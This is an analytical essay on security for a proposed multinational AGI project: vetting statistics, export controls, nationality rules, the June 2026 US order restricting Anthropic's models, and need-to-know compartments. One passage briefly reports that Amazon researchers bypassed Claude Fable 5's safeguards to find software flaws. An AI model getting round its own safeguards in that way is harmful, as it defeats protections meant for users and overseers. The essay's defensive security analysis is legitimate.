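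The assumption that a spy service can choose its entry point is the most doubtful of the three. To enter through the weakest member, the service needs a strong AI researcher who is a citizen of that country or can be cleared there, and there may be very few. Recruiting someone who already has access is often easier, whatever their nationality. The weakest member also isn't necessarily the smallest or newest. Rainer Rupp, who spied on NATO headquarters for East Germany for more than a decade, was West German.

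A member country that wants to spy on the project will clear its own agents, however strictly it vets everyone else. Raising every member to the same vetting standard would not prevent this.

The usual reply is that second checks and graded access stop one member's weak vetting from exposing the whole project. A second check works well if it is independent. In the example, a project office that caught 60% of the hostile applicants it saw would cut the share admitted through the weak member from 80% to 32%, below the 40% for random entry with no second check. But if the office mostly reread the weak member's file, the share would stay close to 80%. The office therefore needs its own interviews, its own referees and information from other members.

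Under graded access, cleared staff would not all have the same access. A newcomer would begin with ordinary work and would need further checks and some years of good conduct before getting access to the weights. This should protect the weights fairly well, because few people need to handle them directly. It protects research insights much less, since a junior engineer may learn a valuable training method in the first month. The weakest-member argument therefore remains a serious objection to automatic recognition for anyone who will work on the project's main research, even if it has less force for the weights.

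### What a 60% check would do

Suppose a project has 3,000 staff, of whom three are hostile. A background check catches 60% of hostile people and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones:

- Hostile people flagged: 3 × 0.60 = 1.8
- Honest people flagged: 2,997 × 0.05 = about 150
- Total flagged: about 152
- Hostile people missed: 3 × 0.40 = 1.2

The check flags about 152 people, of whom about two are spies, and misses about one other spy. If the project dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose 150 honest employees to remove two spies. The chance that at least one spy remained would still be 78%, assuming the check's failures are independent.

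A second, independent check could either catch more of the hostile people or clear more of the honest ones. If the project gave everyone the same check again and counted a flag from either round, it would catch 84% of the hostile people but wrongly flag about 292 honest ones. If it instead thoroughly investigated only the 152 people already flagged, and upheld the flag for 80% of the hostile people and 10% of the honest ones, about 16 people would remain under suspicion, one or two of them hostile. But the project would then have caught only 48% of the hostile staff, because the investigation would wrongly clear some of those the first check had flagged. The project could use the first approach for a few custodians and the second for everyone else.

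The average error rate also doesn't show how errors are distributed among staff. Suppose half the staff have close relatives in countries that the check treats as risky, and the check wrongly flags 9% of these staff and 1% of the rest. The average is still 5%, but 135 of the 150 honest people flagged would come from the first half. If most of those 135 came from two or three member states, those governments would probably object, and the board might weaken the check for everyone. Investigators should look for evidence about the individual before restricting anyone's work.

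Nobody has measured these rates for an AI laboratory. The example uses 60% for convenience, and the true figure might be much lower for a trained agent.

### Dual nationals

The United States used to be stricter about dual nationals who made use of their other citizenship. Holding a current foreign passport could count against an applicant. ClearanceJobs (2017) calls the revised guideline on foreign preference SEAD-4's only major change to the criteria. Since 2017, using a right of foreign citizenship has not by itself disqualified an applicant, unless it conflicts with US interests or the applicant tries to hide it.

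For people with several nationalities, NATO advises the host state to obtain assurances from the other countries where appropriate, subject to its own security policy. This discretion matters because the other country would learn from a request that one of its citizens is about to gain access to secrets, which could make that person a target. If a Canadian researcher also holds the citizenship of a hostile state, Canada and the project would do better not to ask.

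### People who have lived in five countries

A typical AI researcher might grow up in India, study in Britain, work in Canada and the United States, and then join a laboratory in the Netherlands. No single government would know much about this person. British clearance officials normally expect at least five years of UK residence for the standard high-level check and ten for the most intensive one. Many excellent researchers would fail that test without having done anything wrong.

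The project could ask all five countries for records. If each had an 80% chance of sending a useful answer, the chance of getting all five would be 33%. Former supervisors in each country may know the person well and can fill some gaps as referees, but they know more about the person's research than about any debts. For short gaps, the best solution is probably to offer less sensitive work and grant more access as the project gets to know the person.

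Vetting also causes delays. AI Frontiers notes that an ordinary US government background check can take months or even years. The SL5 draft allows provisional access during vetting if other safeguards make up for the missing checks. NATO's emergency rule for contractors is narrower. It requires the consent of whoever produced the information, applies only to citizens of NATO countries, and excludes top-secret material. A joint project in a hurry would be tempted to grant many exceptions. It should at least count them and set an end date for each.

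### Refugees and states that won't share records

Asking a refugee's home government about them is especially risky, because it may lie and the inquiry could endanger relatives who still live there. Its reports can be true, though. MI5 discounted a Nazi report that Klaus Fuchs was a communist, and the report was correct. Vetting officers should treat such a report as a lead to check elsewhere, never as proof. They can interview other refugees, look at the person's conduct since arriving and wait for a longer record to build up.

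Some states will refuse to share records or will share only what suits them. This affects a large part of the field. An AI Frontiers article cites an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and it warns that background checks on many of the people a national project would want might be impossible to complete.

When a researcher's background records are missing, a project shouldn't assume the researcher is either trustworthy or guilty. It could assign them work where a leak would do limited damage, or pair them with colleagues and rely more on technical controls. These restrictions would be unfair to some honest people, and the project would lose part of their talent, but giving researchers full access without those records would be unfair to everyone whose work they could steal.

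### Privacy and employment law

Employment law can obstruct vetting. In California, where most frontier AI companies have their headquarters, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer buys a background report from an outside firm. The employer must tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Just Security cites Senate testimony from Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. He argued that the act can prevent checks for foreign influence, because companies shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns.

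Lyons is reasonably concerned about reports that could reveal a source. But the same rules let an innocent applicant discover that investigators confused her with someone of the same name, an easy mistake when records come from several countries and alphabets. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation on access. This might work for AI companies if the US government keeps its 2026 promise to help them with vetting. In a joint project, however, the other members would have to accept US advice without seeing the reasons for it.

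Monitoring also faces legal limits. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether their proposed monitoring would be possible for companies in US states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

In Europe, Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises the processing and provides suitable safeguards. The applicant's consent alone isn't enough. A company in Paris would need a basis in law to copy the SL5 draft's periodic criminal-record checks. Stricter rules also apply to data about health, political opinions and sex life, all of which could come up in questions based on SEAD-4.

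A treaty could settle most of this by giving the project its own vetting rules and immunity from national employment suits. The project would then need a fair way for staff to challenge decisions. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), a case about the European Space Agency, the European Court of Human Rights accepted such immunity partly because the workers had other reasonable ways to protect their rights. CERN's staff can take disputes to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization.

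The difficult part of vetting would be handling secret evidence. Under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), US contractor staff who face being refused a clearance receive a statement of reasons and can ask for a hearing. A joint project could adopt a similar procedure and let a small panel from several countries examine any evidence that a member country wouldn't show the applicant. Some members would still refuse to show the panel their intelligence, and the project would have to decide whether one government's unexplained objection was enough to keep someone off the project.

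### Who can punish a leak?

The project could dismiss a leaker and sue for damages, but it would have no criminal courts or prisons. It would rely on its members to prosecute, and their secrecy laws often protect only their own national secrets. If a Japanese employee working in Canada gave a training method to a third country, Canadian law might treat this as theft of a trade secret, Japanese law might not cover it, and the United States might want to prosecute but have no jurisdiction. NATO also relies on its members, since its contractor staff acknowledge penalties under their own nation's law.

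Article 194 of the Euratom Treaty offers a model. It requires everyone who learns Euratom's protected information through their work to keep it secret, including contractors and people who have left. Each member state must treat a breach of this duty as a breach of its own laws on state security or professional secrets. It must also prosecute any offender within its jurisdiction if the Commission or another member state concerned asks it to. Under a similar rule, Canada could prosecute the Japanese employee in the example as if the secret were Canadian. If he had gone home, Japan would have to prosecute him at Canada's request.

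A clause like this would close the legal gap between members, and a project should have one in its founding treaty. It wouldn't reach a thief who fled to a non-member, as Khan did when he returned to Pakistan. It would also do little against a member state that had ordered the theft, since that state would be unlikely to prosecute its own agent vigorously. Even an honest government might avoid a trial that would reveal how it found the leak. For those cases the treaty would need penalties for the state itself, such as suspending its access to new models.

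## Nationality rules and export controls

US export-control law can bar a researcher from a technology because of her nationality, even if she has passed individual vetting. This matters for a joint project because MacAskill and Belfield would both put at least half of its computers in the United States.

### The deemed-export rule

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian technology that also has military uses. Under these rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. For example, an engineer in California who shows a controlled chip design to a Dutch colleague has legally exported it to the Netherlands.

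The term "foreign person" excludes US citizens, lawful permanent residents (green card holders), refugees and people granted asylum. An engineer on a temporary work visa is therefore a foreign person, while a colleague from the same country with a green card is not. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, had a green card, so he would not have counted as a foreign person.

If someone has had several nationalities, only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts under the EAR. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military technology, every citizenship the person has ever held counts. An engineer who was born in Iran and became a Canadian is therefore Canadian under the EAR, but both Canadian and Iranian under the ITAR.

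If exporting a technology to a country requires a licence, an employer must get one before showing the technology to a national of that country. According to Just Security, each application covers one person and includes a résumé, and the employer must keep the person away from the controlled work while officials decide. Exceptions let companies release some technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence. No comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, and the policy under the ITAR is to refuse licences for them.

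It is unclear how much of a frontier project's work these rules control. In January 2025 the US government created a separate export category for the weights of the largest closed models, though Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes that the control did not apply to some deemed exports. The government said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it removed the category in November 2026. A model's answers can still be controlled technology. For example, according to Just Security, testing a model for dangerous chemical or biological knowledge could release controlled information to whoever runs the test.

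### Technology control plans

Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have employed foreign staff under the deemed-export rule for decades. They do it with a technology control plan, a written set of procedures for who may reach controlled technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), looks for six elements in such a plan:

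- commitment from management
- physical security
- information security
- screening of personnel
- training
- self-evaluation

A good plan for managing access to controlled information confines the licensing problem to a few posts and lets everyone else work normally. Just Security recommends such a plan for every frontier laboratory whose foreign staff might reach controlled information. It also proposes that these laboratories log what staff ask their models and what the models answer. Access logs in other fields show which stored files someone opened, but an AI model can produce controlled information that nobody had stored.

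For a joint project, those logs would themselves be a security risk, because a complete record of researchers' questions would reveal much of the research. The project would have to guard the logs as closely as the insights and decide which governments' auditors could read them.

### Ties instead of passports

Section 126.18 of the ITAR is a better model for a multinational project than the deemed-export rule because it covers employers outside the United States, including international organisations. If such an employer has US permission to hold unclassified military technology, its employees from third countries can use that technology without a separate licence, as long as the employer guards against diversion. Diversion is the transfer of technology to people who have no permission to hold it. To guard against it, the employer can rely on security clearances from the host government or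 screen employees itself.

The screening checks for "substantive contacts" with countries under US arms restrictions, such as China and Russia. These include regular travel to one of these countries, continuing contact with its agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. Nationality alone doesn't bar anyone, but a person with substantive contacts is presumed under the rule to be a diversion risk.

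A passport rule would exclude an engineer who was born in China, left at four and knows nobody there, but admit a British engineer who flies to Beijing every month to advise a company. A test based on foreign contacts would do the opposite, which makes more sense if the worry is that someone will pass on secrets.

The test would still catch too many people if the project applied it mechanically. A weekly call to a mother in Shanghai is continuing contact with a Chinese national, and many of a joint project's best researchers would make calls like that. The project should treat a contact as a reason to ask questions, and restrict access only if the answers show that someone could put pressure on the researcher.

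Japan's export rules also take account of a person's foreign ties. Since 2022 they have covered technology passed to people living in Japan, including Japanese citizens, who are under strong foreign influence, for example because a foreign government pays them.

### June 2026

At the start of June 2026, US policy seemed to be moving towards helping companies keep their foreign staff. Officials had earlier suggested banning foreign employees at US laboratories from using frontier models, but industry objections kept the ban out of a 2 June executive order, according to reporting by The Information cited by Just Security.

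A few days later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days to protect the most advanced American AI. The help "may include" vetting personnel, sharing intelligence about threats and securing data centres. This is an offer, and the memorandum states that it creates no enforceable rights. A project owned by nine governments might not qualify, since the offer is for private companies that hold American technology.

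On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter. According to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, the official reason was a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models.

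According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but complied. Because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The government had acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic claims that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same flaws. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of this, but it also reports that government researchers who tested its safeguards found them extraordinarily strong.

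The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. The department's letter relied partly on a provision about military intelligence in particular countries, yet it applied to all foreigners. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Four members of Congress from both parties asked what criteria the department had used and who could restore access (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

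On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. It gave the same permission to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff, but left the controls on Fable 5 in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's warning that he could change the terms, and reports that he could alter the list "at any time".

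He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited his department's assessment of the remaining risk of diversion and confirmed that deemed exports no longer needed a licence. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter against the Amazon technique, and it promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

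The withdrawal applied only to those two models, so the department could send a similar letter about the next one. Its main rule since then took effect on 19 November and deals mostly with chips and data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirm that the rule also abolished the export category for model weights. This makes the legal position of weights less clear, because in June the department claimed power over whole models without using that category.

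### The same order inside a joint project

The June order hurt the United States because Anthropic had to shut out Americans too. A joint project would know the nationality of everyone with access, so it could comply by locking out only non-Americans. The Americans could then carry on alone with a model that nine governments had paid for.

Suppose the main US site has 1,000 staff, of whom 400 are Americans or permanent residents. If an export rule restricted the model to those 400, the other 600 would lose access the same day. They would include most of the foreign auditors and the foreign member of every mixed-nationality pair that approves operations on the weights. All work on the weights would then stop unless managers waived the two-person rule, which would remove the check meant to restrain the host country.

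The other members would have no vote on an export order, because it comes from a US government department and the project's voting rules would not apply to it. Their board representatives would also be foreign persons, so they might not be allowed to see the model under discussion.

A similar order could also apply to a copy of the model at a site abroad, such as in London or Tokyo, because the June letter covered re-exports and transfers within other countries. Britain or Japan could refuse to enforce the order, but an American company that had built the model for the project would still face US penalties for violating it, so it would probably comply.

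The November rule also gives the US government some control over chips outside the United States. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that provides more than the computing power of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule still applies if a site changes its use after the chips arrive. MacAskill would let China join as a non-founding member, but under this rule a project site in Japan might need US permission to share much computing power with Chinese companies.

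A commercial product can tolerate an 18-day interruption, but for a project on the verge of AGI, 18 days without foreign staff or auditors might be long enough for the host to copy the weights and take control. The June order had a different purpose, and nothing suggests that the US government meant to take the models for itself. But a host that wanted to seize a project could start with a similar order, and for the first few days the other members could not tell whether that was its purpose.

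Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode before the G7 as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*.

### The case for excluding rivals' nationals

A licence system assumes that some foreigners are safe to admit. Some American politicians reject this for nationals of rival states, above all China. Their argument has three premises:

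1. The rival state can compel its nationals to hand over what they know.
2. Vetting can't detect pressure that begins after someone is hired.
3. A theft would cost more than the lost talent.

If all three hold, a project should turn these people away however honest they are. Good references or a clean record do not easily answer this argument, because it concerns what a state might force a loyal employee to do.

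The usual evidence for the first premise is Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law.

In January 2026, eleven senators asked the Energy Department to bar Chinese nationals from its 17 national laboratories, in a letter that Sen. Lankford's office published as *Lankford, Cotton, and Colleagues Urge Department of Energy to Ban Chinese Nationals*. The department had approved about 3,200 Chinese nationals for access in fiscal 2024, not counting permanent residents. The senators argued that vetting would fail because the counterintelligence office has more applicants than it can check, China hides people's links to the Communist Party, and the regime can compel even scientists who don't work for it. New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens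 at National Labs* (2026) attributes an argument based on Chinese law to the senators, but the posted letter cites no Chinese law.

A bill introduced in the House in August goes almost as far. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026), it would bar nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all 17 laboratories and cancel access they already have. But it would let the energy secretary grant waivers when the benefits outweigh the risks, so even the bill's sponsors seem to accept that some of these people are worth admitting.

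### Compulsion and relatives

The first premise is largely true, but nationality is a poor measure of how much pressure a government can put on someone. Article 7 states a duty, but what a government can do to someone who refuses depends on whether it can reach her. If she lives in California, it may have to act through her parents, her property or her next visit home.

Suppose she becomes an American. China does not recognise dual nationality, so she loses her Chinese citizenship and Article 7 no longer binds her. Her parents still live in Shanghai, and an intelligence officer can still visit them. A nationality rule that excluded her before she took the oath would admit her afterwards, although the risk had not changed. Conversely, a Chinese citizen whose whole family has emigrated may be much harder to coerce than a Canadian colleague with a brother in a Chinese prison.

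The premise also applies to more states than its supporters want. Other states, including every founder of a joint project, can put legal or personal pressure on their nationals too. The senators single out China because they expect it to use that power against the United States. Members of a joint project might reasonably fear the same of one another, and no project could exclude the nationals of every state that some member feared.

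### Pressure that begins later

The second premise is true of everyone. Martin and Mercer found that most known insiders became active only after joining. This is a good reason to limit what any one person can take. It supports exclusion by nationality only if a rival's nationals are much more likely than others to come under pressure and the project could not get most of the benefit of excluding them another way.

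An example with invented numbers illustrates how much exclusion might achieve. Suppose a project has 3,000 staff. Of these, 300 are nationals of the rival state, 200 have other passports but close relatives there, and 2,500 have no such ties. Each year, the rival has a 0.1% chance of turning each person in the first two groups and a 0.01% chance of turning each person in the third.

If the project employs everyone, the rival has about a 53% chance of turning at least one person in a year. Excluding the 300 nationals lowers that to about 36%. This is a real improvement, but the project would still need all its other safeguards, and the benefit would shrink if the rival's intelligence service moved its effort to the 2,700 people who remained.

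### What exclusion would cost

Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. People often misquote such figures. This one includes many researchers who are now American citizens.

The most quoted figure for China is 38%, from the think tank MacroPolo. Just Security describes it as the share of all researchers publishing at leading AI conferences who took their first degree in China, but Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* describes it as the share of top AI specialists working in the United States who are Chinese, just ahead of Americans at 37%. The second description matches what MacroPolo published in 2024, using papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference in 2022. The figure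 is therefore four years old, and it counts people by where they took their first degree, so some of those counted as Chinese now hold other passports.

No public figures exist for individual frontier companies. A ban on Chinese nationals would remove fewer than 38% of top candidates in the United States, perhaps far fewer if it exempted permanent residents. The loss would still be heavy, probably more than the tenth of staff in the example above.

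Some of the excluded people would go to work for the rival. The best-known case is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the US government revoked his security clearance on suspicion of communist sympathies, but it never proved that he had spied. After five years under partial house arrest he left for China, where he led the development of its ballistic missiles. If an AI project dismissed its Chinese researchers halfway through, some of them would take their knowledge of its training methods to its competitors.

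People who are never dismissed can also take knowledge home. MeriTalk cites a private intelligence report that found 162 Chinese nationals had worked at Los Alamos and then returned to Chinese universities and research institutes between 1987 and 2021. They could be useful there without having stolen any documents. This supports the senators' case against hiring such people, at least for work whose value lies in what a person remembers, but it is a weaker argument for dismissing people who already know the secrets.

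Whether theft does more harm than losing talent depends on how valuable the lead is. In the example, exclusion cut the yearly risk by about 17 percentage points. If losing those 300 people delayed the project by one month, exclusion would be worthwhile only if a theft erased more than six months of the project's lead (1 ÷ 0.17). If the rival shifted its efforts and the reduction was only half as large, a theft would have to erase more than a year. Both calculations are biased towards exclusion because they assume that every employee the rival turns succeeds in stealing something decisive.

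If a government expects AGI to decide the balance of power, it would consider a theft far worse than losing a year, and on that view the third premise holds. It holds most clearly for the few people who can access the weights or who know the whole training method. Excluding an engineer who improves the cooling system or tests old models would deprive the project of a good colleague and add very little security. The argument therefore justifies strict limits on a few dozen posts much better than it justifies a ban on nationals of any country. Even for those posts, the project should consider where a person's relatives and money are rather than which passport she holds.

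### Discrimination law

An employer that wanted a stricter nationality rule might not be free to adopt one. US immigration law bars most employers from rejecting citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for allegedly refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum. The company had argued that export controls left it no choice, but those controls treat refugees and people with asylum like Americans. The department dropped the case in 2025, so no court decided whether SpaceX had broken the law.

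Workers on temporary visas have less legal protection against citizenship rules. But a separate civil rights law forbids discrimination by national origin, and a company that rejected only people from China would risk breaking it. NDTV reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, wants AI companies to consider hiring limits like those in aerospace. Such limits normally allow permanent residents and refugees of every nationality, so they would be much less strict than the senators want.

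EU law generally forbids employers to discriminate between workers from different EU countries, and only two of MacAskill's nine founding countries, Germany and the Netherlands, belong to the EU. A German site that hired only nationals of the founding countries would therefore need a security exception to reject French and Polish applicants. An international organisation with immunity could set its own hiring rules, as CERN does, but its contractors would remain under national law.

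### A standing exemption

The founders could remove much of this uncertainty by agreeing in the treaty that their nationals don't need licences for the project's work. One model is AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Since September 2024, section 126.7 of the ITAR has let approved organisations in the three countries exchange most military technology without individual licences. Both parties to an exchange must be on a list of authorised users, and technologies on a second list still need a licence.

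Congress made the exemption conditional on the partners having export controls comparable to America's. Australia changed its law in 2024, and one of the changes made it an offence to supply controlled technology to certain foreigners inside Australia without a permit. The founding countries of an AI project should expect a similar demand, and some would have to pass a deemed-export rule like Australia's because they don't have one now.

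A joint AI project would need to adapt the AUKUS exemption in two ways. The exemption should apply to people as well as organisations, so that a Korean engineer keeps her access when she moves from Seoul to the site in Texas. It should also explicitly cover the weights, the research insights and the use of a running model, because the central question in the June letter was whether remote use counts as an export.

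The bigger weakness of AUKUS as a model is that the US government can amend the exemption, which is part of a US regulation. The June order took effect on the day Lutnick signed a letter. A treaty could let a member suspend access for a few days in an emergency, but only if the suspension applied to everyone, including its own nationals. Extending the suspension would require a vote of the founders. A host that ordered a suspension would then lose access too, as the United States did when Anthropic switched its models off. Congress could still override the treaty with a later law, but it would have to do so openly and probably slowly.

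The EU's rules would fit such an exemption fairly well. Its 2021 dual-use regulation controls listed technology that leaves the EU, including by electronic transfer. The regulation has no general equivalent of the deemed-export rule, although it can require permission for technical help to visitors from outside the EU when certain weapons or military uses are involved. A general authorisation already lets companies send most listed items to the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan. South Korea is the only founder outside the EU that isn't on that list, so if the EU started controlling model weights, Germany and the Netherlands could share them with seven of their eight partners but would need separate permission for South Korea. The two countries probably couldn't promise a permanent exemption by themselves, because the EU is responsible for trade policy,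 including most export control.

An exemption limited to members' nationals would not cover a researcher from India or Brazil, who would still need a licence for controlled work at a US site. The project would hire many such people if it recruited as widely as its supporters hope. The treaty could extend the exemption to any employee who passed a contacts test like the one in section 126.18, with the project's own vetting office applying the test. The United States might well refuse to let an international office decide which of these researchers can see US technology. In that case, the project could give them work at sites in other founding countries, as long as US re-export rules did not cover their work there.

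## Need-to-know and everyday precautions

Vetting and nationality rules determine who may join the project, but not what members may see. If everyone could read everything, one spy who got past the checks could take all the research. The project can limit that damage by giving each person access to only the research they need for their work, and it can train staff not to reveal what they know in conversation.

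### Clearance, need-to-know and compartments

A security clearance is a judgement that a person can be trusted with secrets. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person may still see a secret only if her task requires it. A compartment is a body of information open only to the people on a list.

Suppose a Dutch engineer with a top-secret clearance runs the cooling system at the main data centre. Her clearance doesn't entitle her to the recipe for training the next model, because she doesn't need it for her job. If need-to-know is only a principle, a friendly colleague may still explain the recipe to her at lunch. Giving the recipe its own compartment, with a list of the people allowed to know it, lets the colleague check whether she is on the list before discussing it with her.

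The project's own managers would decide what each person needs access to and who goes on each list. The project could therefore set up compartments straight away, even while the member countries were still arguing about whose vetting to accept.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended RAND's security levels to research insights, call compartments the central organising principle for protecting those insights, and the experts they consulted strongly agreed. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. It can't guard all of these equally well, so it has to limit how many people know a whole method and how much a thief can learn from any one source.

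RAND lets each organisation decide where to draw the boundaries. An organisation could, for example, separate the design of new models from the preparation of training data, and general techniques from those that matter mainly for dangerous capabilities.

### One request at five levels

To show how the levels differ, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. A researcher on the team that selects the training data needs to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data. She makes the same request at every level.

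| Level | What separates the recipe from other staff | What the data researcher gets |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Nothing, once an employee has logged in | The whole recipe |
| ISL2 | Managers, who share it only with teams that need it | A summary from the training team's leader |
| ISL3 | A compartment with a codeword and a list of names, which software enforces | An edited summary through a logged channel, which triggers an alert |
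| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | A similar summary after two people approve it, with a hidden mark that identifies her copy |
| ISL5 | A separate shielded site, with its own staff and suppliers | A summary on a portable drive, from authors whose names she never learns |

At ISL2 the recipe's secrecy depends on managers' discipline, but a hacker who takes over the data researcher's account finds much less than before. At ISL3 a spy who asks for material from one compartment after another leaves a pattern that monitoring software can flag. At ISL4 a thief who controls every server belonging to the data team still can't read the recipe. At ISL5 no network connects the compartments and nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive ones, so an attacker has to break into each separately or recruit someone in each.

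The rules for daily life also tighten. At ISL3, staff may not use their own laptops for research or plug in USB drives, and they must lock away their papers. At ISL4, they need permission for foreign travel, must report relationships that could expose them to pressure, and can work remotely only from a few approved offices. Guards may search their bags when they leave. At ISL5, remote work ends, and staff may not discuss the insights outside the approved sites, even face to face.

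These scenarios explain how the safeguards should work, but nobody has tested them at a frontier laboratory. Several of the experts from cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential for defending against states.

The extra security would slow the data researcher down. If each answer takes two working days instead of five minutes, and she needs four rounds of questions, she will wait eight working days instead of 20 minutes. She may also not know what to ask, because she and the other team can't see each other's work.

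ISL5 poses a particular problem for a multinational project because it limits access to people within a single national clearance system, such as cleared Americans, with "no routine sharing with foreign governments or foreign-national staff". RAND would also accept an equivalent verification process, so the project could argue that its own vetting service counts as a single system. But a joint project exists to share its work with foreign governments and staff, so it would have to accept something less than ISL5 for its most valuable insights or reserve them for one member's nationals.

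### How much a shorter list helps

Suppose each person who knows a method has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. If 2,000 people know it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999<sup>2000</sup>, or about 86%. If only 50 people know it, the chance is 1 − 0.999<sup>50</sup>, or about 5%.

Both figures assume that people leak independently. But several colleagues may leave together for the same competitor, and one hidden recorder, like the one Alfozan allegedly planted at OpenAI, could capture a whole meeting. If leaks come in clusters, years without any leak are more common than the formula implies, but years with leaks tend to have more of them.

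Each person's 0.1% risk would also rise once a spy service learned who the 50 people were, because it could ignore the other 1,950. If the risk rose to 2%, the yearly chance of a leak would be 64%. At 4% it would be 87%, so the short list would be no safer than the long one. The risk would reach 4% if the service moved all its effort from 2,000 people to 50 and its results rose in proportion. The results probably wouldn't rise that much, since a second year of flattering the same engineer is likely to achieve less than the first. The project can also do far more to protect 50 people than 2,000, and it should keep the list of names secret.

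Dividing the work into compartments limits what each leak reveals but doesn't make leaks rarer. If the 2,000 staff work in 40 compartments of 50, the chance that somebody leaks something is still 86%, but that person gives away one compartment's material instead of everything. If a rival needed material from four particular compartments to reproduce a training method, the chance that all four would leak in the same year is about one in 176,000, again assuming leaks are independent. That figure overstates the protection, because a rival with good researchers might need only one or two of the four and could work out the rest.

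### Compartments by subject or by nationality

An ordinary laboratory would divide its work by subject. A joint project could also divide it by nationality, so that British staff saw one part and Japanese staff another. Governments already restrict documents this way. The American marking NOFORN, for example, bars release to foreign nationals.

With national compartments, each founding country's staff would work on a separate ninth of the project, so a member government could steal only that ninth through its own people. If every subject compartment instead included staff from all nine founders, a government that could call on all its nationals would get the complete method.

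National compartments would remove one of the project's better safeguards. Two-person approval can restrain a member state if the two people come from different countries, but everyone in a national compartment would come from the same one. A government could then copy its own part of the work without a foreign witness. The project would also have to separate the engineers best suited to solving a problem together, and decide where to place researchers with two nationalities. All staff would know that the project regarded them as possible agents of their own governments, which might make them less willing to report an approach from those governments.

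As a compromise, the project could divide each of its few most valuable methods among four subject compartments and keep each country's nationals out of one of them. Each compartment would still have staff from six or seven of the nine founders, so mixed pairs would remain possible. No member could assemble a whole method from its own nationals alone, but two members could still do so by pooling what they knew. The United States might also refuse to be excluded from any part of a project it hosted and largely paid for.

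A less divisive option is to find out which member leaks. At ISL4, RAND suggests "canary traps", which give each recipient a slightly different version of a secret so that a leaked copy identifies its source. The project could give each of nine ministries a slightly different date for the next training run. Canary traps suit schedules better than research, because an engineer who received an altered training recipe might waste weeks on it.

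### Groves, Oppenheimer and the colloquium

The Manhattan Project strictly compartmentalized information but also tried an exception. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, limited what people knew at every site. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers learned only what their jobs required and could discuss those jobs only with designated supervisors. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

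Goldberg (1995) points out in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but as only one of many parts of the project. The need-to-know rule made sense to him. A machine operator in a uranium plant could do her job without knowing what the uranium was for, but a physicist working on a bomb that nobody had built couldn't always tell which colleague had the missing idea.

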